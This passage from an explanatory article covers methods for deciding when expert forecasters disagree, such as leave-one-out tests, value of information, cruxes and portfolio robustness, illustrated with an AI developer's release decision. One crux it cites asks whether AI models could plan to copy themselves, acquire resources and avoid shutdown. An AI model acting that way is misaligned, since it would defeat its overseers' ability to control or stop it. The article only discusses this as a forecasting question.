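| E (60%) | Hold back | 4.0 | A third lower |

The best option differs between rows, so the choice depends on who was asked. The regrets show how much that matters. Forecasters at 4.9% and 5.1% would also disagree about the best option, but each would expect a regret of at most 0.08 from the other's choice, so the developer could stop the analysis there. The last column shows that D's advice would change after a modest revision to the forecast, while A's would change only if A's forecast were wrong by a factor of fifty.

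Even if five rows match, they could share an error, or the loss table could be wrong. Repeating the calculation with a harsher loss table takes a minute and partly checks whether a wrong table affects the decision.

### Leaving forecasters out

The leave-one-out test repeats the pooling with each forecaster removed in turn.

| Left out | Mean | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2%, safeguards | 2.4%, release | 2%, release |
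| A | 16.5%, safeguards | 5.3%, safeguards | 2.5%, release |
| B | 16.3%, safeguards | 3.0%, release | 2.5%, release |
| C | 16.0%, safeguards | 2.6%, release | 2%, release |
| D | 15.8%, safeguards | 2.3%, release | 1.5%, release |
| E | 1.5%, release | 0.9%, release | 1.5%, release |

If the developer uses the mean, the choice changes only when E is left out. If it uses the geometric pool, the choice changes only when A is left out, because A's 0.1% keeps the pooled estimate below 5%. Even without A, safeguards are better by only 0.2. The developer therefore has to choose a pooling method before it can say which forecaster is decisive. The median passes the test easily, but only because E's estimate has almost no effect on it.

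Removing one person at a time can miss the combined influence of two people who hold the same view. Suppose a sixth expert also says 60%. The mean is then 21%, and removing either of the two high forecasts leaves 13.2%, so the developer still adds safeguards. Removing both leaves 1.5%, and the developer releases the model as is. A better version of the test finds the smallest number of people whose removal changes the choice. For a yes-or-no event this is quick even with a large panel, since the developer only has to try removing the highest or the lowest forecasts.

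Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, combined the views of 16 climate scientists on how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. One scientist was certain that the answer lay between 0.06 and 1 degree, while most of the others expected a few degrees. Including that scientist made little difference to the linear pool, which mostly covered 1 to 5 degrees either way. But a Bayesian combination, which multiplies the experts' distributions together, went from a 98% chance of between 1.6 and 2.8 degrees without the outlier to putting all the probability between 0.7 and 1 degree, the only range that nobody had ruled out.

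This sensitivity came largely from scientists giving some values zero probability. When Hammitt and Shlyakhter gave every scientist's distribution longer tails, so that no value was impossible, the outlier had far less effect. If a single forecaster decides the result, the analyst should therefore check whether that forecaster meant "impossible" or just "very unlikely" by a zero.

### Break-even weights

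Removing E sets E's weight to zero, but the developer may want to know what happens in between. Let h be one forecaster's probability, m the average of the others' probabilities, and p* a switching probability. The forecaster's break-even weight is

w = (p* − m) / (h − m).

For E, h is 60% and m is 1.525%, so safeguards are best when E's weight is between about 6% and 66%, the limits mentioned earlier. The developer needs to settle a dispute over whether E deserves a weight of 3% or 10%, but not one over whether E deserves 10% or 50%, because safeguards are best at both of those weights.

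The calculation assumes that the remaining weight is split equally among A to D. The first break-even weight would be 3.5% if D got all of it and 8.2% if A did. The second would stay between 65% and 67%. The result is therefore fairly robust to how the developer divides weight among the four low forecasters.

Knowing the break-even weight, the developer can investigate whether there is at least a 6% chance that E is the one who is right, rather than exactly how much weight E deserves.

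### Resampled panels

Bootstrapping gives a rough idea of how much the developer's choice depends on which five people happened to be invited. The developer draws five names at random from the original five, putting each name back before the next draw, so some forecasters may appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then pools the forecasts for the names drawn, records the best option, and repeats the process.

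A panel of five has only 3,125 possible draws, so the shares can be exact.

| Pool | Release as is | Safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32.8% | 66.6% | 0.7% |
| Geometric pool | 75.5% | 24.3% | 0.2% |
| Median | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |

With the mean, about a third of the resampled panels lead to a plain release, because E is missing from them. With the median, no resampled panel leads to safeguards. The decision switches directly from release to holding back once E fills three of the five places.

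These shares describe panels drawn independently from people like A to E, in the same proportions, and are not probabilities that an option is right. Resampling can't add a school of thought that the organisers failed to invite. With five forecasters, the shares also depend heavily on who the five were, so the method is more useful for a panel of fifty.

### The value of learning who is right

If the developer could find out which forecaster was right before choosing, it would take that forecaster's best option, with an expected loss of 0.1, 1, 2, 3 or 12 depending on the forecaster. With equal weights, these losses average 3.62, compared with 6.64 for choosing safeguards now. The information would therefore reduce the expected loss by 3.02, which is also the average of the five regrets in the first table.

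The general formula compares choosing before the information arrives with choosing afterwards:

value of information = min over a of E[L(a)] − E[min over a of E(L(a) | result)].

The first term is the lowest expected loss available today. The second is the average of the lowest expected losses after each possible result. To put a value on learning who is right, the developer has to treat each forecaster's weight in the pool as the probability that the forecaster is right, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter do.

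Learning whether the capability is present would be worth more than learning who is right. The developer would release a harmless model at no loss and hold back a dangerous one at a loss of 12, so its expected loss would be 12 × 13.2%, or 1.59. This information is worth 5.06, of which 3.02 comes from learning who is right and 2.03 is the average value of then learning whether the capability is present.

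Whether to pay for a perfect test also depends on who was asked. The test is worth 0.09 under A's forecast, 0.9 under B's, 1.8 under C's, 2.6 under D's and 4.8 under E's. If it cost 1, C, D and E would all buy it, although C and D disagree with E about the release.

Real tests are imperfect. Imagine an experiment on E's theory that has a 90% chance of a positive result if E is right and a 10% chance if one of the others is. A positive result would raise the pooled probability to 42%, and the developer would hold the model back. A negative one would lower it to 3.1%, and the developer would release the model as is. The chance of a positive result is 26%, so the expected loss is 0.26 × 12 + 0.74 × 3.1, or 5.4. The experiment is worth about 1.2. (The two possible probabilities, weighted by their chances, average back to 13.2%. They always must, since someone who expected the evidence to raise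 their estimate should have raised it already.)

The most uncertain quantity isn't always the best one to investigate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. The cancer risk depended on how much coffee people drank, how much solvent stayed in it, and how potent the solvent was. Potency was by far the most uncertain, and perfect knowledge of it would have been worth 93% as much as perfect knowledge of the risk. But potency was hard to measure. Under illustrative assumptions about how accurate each kind of research would be, measuring the solvent left in the coffee was worth about a hundred times as much as studying the solvent's potency.

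Overconfident forecasters can make information look far less valuable than it is. In typical experiments, between 20% and 45% of true values fall outside ranges that people are 98% sure of. Hammitt and Shlyakhter examined 382 forecasts of US energy demand in 1990, treating the published ranges as one standard deviation either way. Assuming losses that grew with the square of the error, perfect information was worth 668 times as much as a bell curve based on those ranges implied. Without the 67 worst misses, the factor was still about 15.

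Something similar would happen if the developer relied on A. A perfect test is worth 0.09 at A's 0.1%, but 4.4 if A should have said 5%. Overconfidence can also make information look more valuable than it is. Someone who is wrongly sure that a dispute is close can overvalue evidence about it, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter construct a case in which a distribution that is too narrow has the same effect.

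Like the US climate guide, Hammitt and Shlyakhter also suggest trying each expert's distribution separately, though they go on to combine them as well.

### Questions that could narrow a dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured the value of information in a different way, by how much an answer would change people's beliefs. For the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would shift participants' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Call the catastrophe U and a possible crux C. Each participant gave the probability of C, and the probability of U both if C happened and if it didn't. The crux's value to that participant is

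VOI = P(C) × K[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U | not C), P(U)],

where K[q, p] = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

K is zero if the forecast doesn't change and grows with the size of the change. The total is the improvement in logarithmic score that the participant expects from learning the answer. This total is hard to interpret, so the researchers divide it by the value of learning U itself.

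In one of their illustrations, a worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance. If the crux happens, the forecast of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives the crux a value of 0.013. This is about 5% of the maximum, 0.244, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The median worried participant's own best question also reached about 5% of the maximum, while the median sceptic's reached 9.5%.

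No single question did that well for a whole group. The best one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from AI would reach 5% by 2030, and its median value was 1.2% of the maximum. The best one for the worried group was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and its median value was 2.4% of the maximum. Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% and whether the government would require AI systems to pass tests before deployment.

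Each side had eleven people, so luck affects such rankings. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the groups, the sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples. The order of most lower-ranked questions was mainly noise.

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate a "value of discrimination", the expected fall in disagreement between a pair. For forecasts a and b, their measure of disagreement amounts to

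D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b),

and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C].

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means the pair should expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

The strongest crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair was a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%.

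| Answer | Probability for the pair | Sceptic's forecast | Worried participant's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push this pair further apart. They should expect to converge only because "no" is more likely and would reassure the worried participant. Their disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure, and the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, from 22.7 points.

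The question about the five safety researchers had the opposite effect, as its median pair would expect to disagree 10% more after learning the answer. The worried member of that pair would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic would ignore the researchers either way.

These measures track beliefs, but a decision-maker also needs to know whether the answer would change a choice. Suppose the first pair's forecasts were about the developer's capability, with its switching probabilities of 5% and 40%. After either answer, the sceptic would still release the model as is and the worried participant would still add safeguards, so even the best crux in the study would not change either person's choice. If the choice instead switched at 20%, a "no" would lead the worried participant to choose the same option as the sceptic.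 The developer should therefore use the same conditional forecasts to rank questions by how much their answers would reduce its expected loss.

There may be more informative forecasting questions about AI risk than the popular ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three highly skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds about extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The researchers compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

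The best popular question reached 0.28% of the maximum value. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding ineffectively, reached 6.3%, but its answer isn't due until 2050. The best new question due by 2030, about AI systems that, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, reached 3.6%. The ninefold figure is rough because only eight people, all relatively sceptical, made these forecasts, and they made them quickly and about very unlikely events. The interviews also took a lot of staff time, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

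### Testing a shared assumption

A decision can pass all the tests so far even if every forecaster is wrong for the same reason. To check for this, the developer first has to name the assumption they share. In the running example, forecasters A to D may all trust the same safety evaluation.

The developer can ask each forecaster for three numbers: the chance that the evaluation is valid, the probability of the capability if it is, and the probability of the capability if it isn't. These imply an overall forecast, which may not match the forecaster's original one. Suppose A still says 0.1% overall, but also gives a 10% chance that the evaluation is invalid and a 50% probability of the capability in that case. The last two numbers imply an overall probability of at least 5%, so A has to revise at least one of the three estimates. A mismatch like this is a good sign that the forecaster has been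 treating a premise as certain.

Next, the developer makes the table of best options twice, once assuming the evaluation is valid and once assuming it is invalid. In the first table, A to D favour a plain release and E favours holding back. In the second, if A to D all say 50%, all five favour holding back. The developer may therefore learn more from checking the evaluation than from hiring a sixth expert.

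Conditional questions need careful wording. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that "if the government regulates AI, how high is the risk?" can be read in two ways. Forecasters might consider only how regulation would affect the risk, or they might also consider everything its adoption by 2030 would reveal, possibly including that AI had become alarming. Most of the participants seem to have read it the second way. The developer should say which reading it intends, although this won't help with assumptions that nobody has identified.

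A second test groups the forecasters by the model or data they use and gives each group one vote. With A to D in one group and E in the other, the results depend much less on the pooling rule:

| Grouping | Mean | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate forecasters | 13.2%, safeguards | 2.4%, release | 2%, release |
| A to D, and E | 30.8%, safeguards | 10.4%, safeguards | 30.8%, safeguards |
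| A to C, D, and E | 21.3%, safeguards | 6.1%, safeguards | 3%, release |

If D turns out to have run a separate test, the median goes back to a plain release (last row), so a developer that uses the median should be sure about the grouping. Giving each group one vote also overcorrects when the members have some evidence of their own. And it gives E half the weight, which is hard to justify if E has only a hunch.

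The third test varies the correlation instead of drawing hard lines between groups. Take the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which the developer started at 10%, each separate low answer halved the odds, and E's answer multiplied them by four. If the four low answers are worth m independent ones, the odds are

(1/9) × 4 × (1/2)^m.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters gives a rough value for m. The earlier results of 2.7% and 18% correspond to no correlation and perfect correlation, respectively. At a correlation of 0.1, m is about 3.1 and the probability reaches 5%, so the developer would switch to safeguards. At 0.39, the average that Cooke found across 40 expert panels, the probability is 11%. The developer only has to judge whether the correlation is above 0.1, which it almost certainly is if the four forecasters read the same evaluation.

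Assuming more dependence doesn't always have this much effect. In the climate example, Hammitt and Shlyakhter varied the dependence between scientists in their Bayesian combination. Even when they assumed that each scientist had a 90% chance of erring in the same direction as any other, the combined range hardly changed and remained much narrower than most of the individual ones. It resembled the linear pool only when they assumed perfect dependence and left out the outlier.

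Finally, the developer can compare the same people's past forecasts with the outcomes and calculate, for each pair of forecasters, how closely their errors moved together. It should measure each error from the true answer, without first subtracting the person's average error, because that subtraction would remove the bias the forecasters share. A short record gives only a rough estimate. If two people's errors on ten unrelated questions have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The errors may also be related for a reason that doesn't apply to the new question.

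### Many options at once

A table of best options becomes less useful when a funder can choose among thousands of combinations of projects, because each forecaster may favour a slightly different combination even if those combinations share most of their projects.

In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) use a rule they call belief dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well under every forecaster's distribution and better under at least one. The analyst discards every dominated combination of projects, then looks at which projects appear in the remaining combinations.

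Suppose a developer can afford two of five safety projects. In this invented example, one forecaster thinks AI risk is low, another thinks it is high, and each estimates the benefit of every project. The benefit of funding two projects is the sum of their individual benefits.

| Project | Benefit under the low forecast | Benefit under the high forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Better security | 6 | 6 |
| Fraud filters | 5 | 1 |
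| Containment research | 1 | 8 |
| Outside testing | 4 | 6 |
| Public reporting | 3 | 3 |

Three of the ten possible pairs remain. Security with fraud filters gives benefits of 11 and 7, security with containment research 7 and 14, and security with outside testing 10 and 12. All three include security, so the developer can start on it at once and drop public reporting, which is in none of them. The forecasters' disagreement affects only the choice of what to pair with security.

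The pair with outside testing has the highest average benefit, and under either forecast its benefit is at most 2 below that of the best pair. But a list of each forecaster's favourite would leave it out, because it isn't the best under either forecast. Baker, Bosetti and Salo applied the method to public spending on clean-energy research, where groups of experts had given conflicting forecasts of how far funding would improve each technology. They found portfolios that optimising for any one set of beliefs would have missed, and individual investments that were robust to the disagreement.

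The method tends to rule out fewer options as forecasters are added, because each new forecaster might rate a poor option well. Like maximality, it rules out none of the developer's three options. It is most useful when there are many projects and the forecasters agree about some of them.

*Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2015) lets the decision-maker choose how far the forecasters' weights can move from equal. For each option, the analyst finds the best and worst expected results that any allowed set of weights can produce, then takes an average of the two, weighted by how pessimistic the decision-maker is. A maximum distance of zero gives the linear pool with equal weights, while the largest possible distance allows any one forecaster to have all the weight.

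For a fully pessimistic developer in the running example, the worst weights are those that favour E. In ordinary straight-line distance, the weights of five forecasters can be at most 0.89 from equal weights. The developer adds safeguards up to a distance of 0.51, where E's weight reaches 66%, and holds the model back beyond that. People who worry about unequal expertise can then debate whether E should get that much weight.

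Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their model to a survey of solar-energy experts, whose forecasts depended on how much governments spent on research. The case for spending more held despite the experts' disagreement, and if anything became stronger when the model took that disagreement into account. A funder of AI safety research could copy this design, since the experts it consults are also likely to disagree about what extra money would achieve.

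### What to report

A report on the developer's decision should give every forecast as first stated, any later revision, and the exact question asked. It should also include the loss table with its switching probabilities, the best option and regrets under each forecast, and the choice under each pooling rule. It can give in one line each the smallest number of forecasters whose removal changes the choice and the break-even weight of any decisive forecaster. Letters can replace forecasters' names, but readers need to know which forecasters used the same evaluation, data or model.

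How forecasts are displayed affects what people do with them. In the first of their experiments on blankets for alpacas, Sarma and colleagues showed 156 people seven temperature forecasts, either as separate curves or as a band marking only the outermost two. The display made almost no difference in this experiment, where the forecasts were evenly spread. With either display, people acted as if they gave the coldest forecast about three quarters of the weight and the mildest about a quarter.

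The second experiment used only separate curves, with 19 forecasts close together and one outlier. When the outlier was the coldest forecast, the average participant gave the mild end of the range about 64% of the weight, and about four in ten people gave it so much weight that they had probably ignored the outlier.

A band looks the same no matter how many forecasts cluster at one end, so Sarma and colleagues suggest it for cases where the clustering shouldn't influence the decision. But the band hides how many forecasters hold each view, which matters if they worked independently. A developer could print the band for a quick impression, with the separate forecasts beneath it.

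Participants also misjudged when to switch. The task's switching probability was 20%, but in the first experiment they waited, on average, until the chance of frost was about 31%. They were members of the public recruited online, and a company's risk team might do better. Still, it would be easy to mark 5% and 40% on the developer's chart and write each forecaster's best option next to their forecast, so that nobody has to work out the thresholds by eye.
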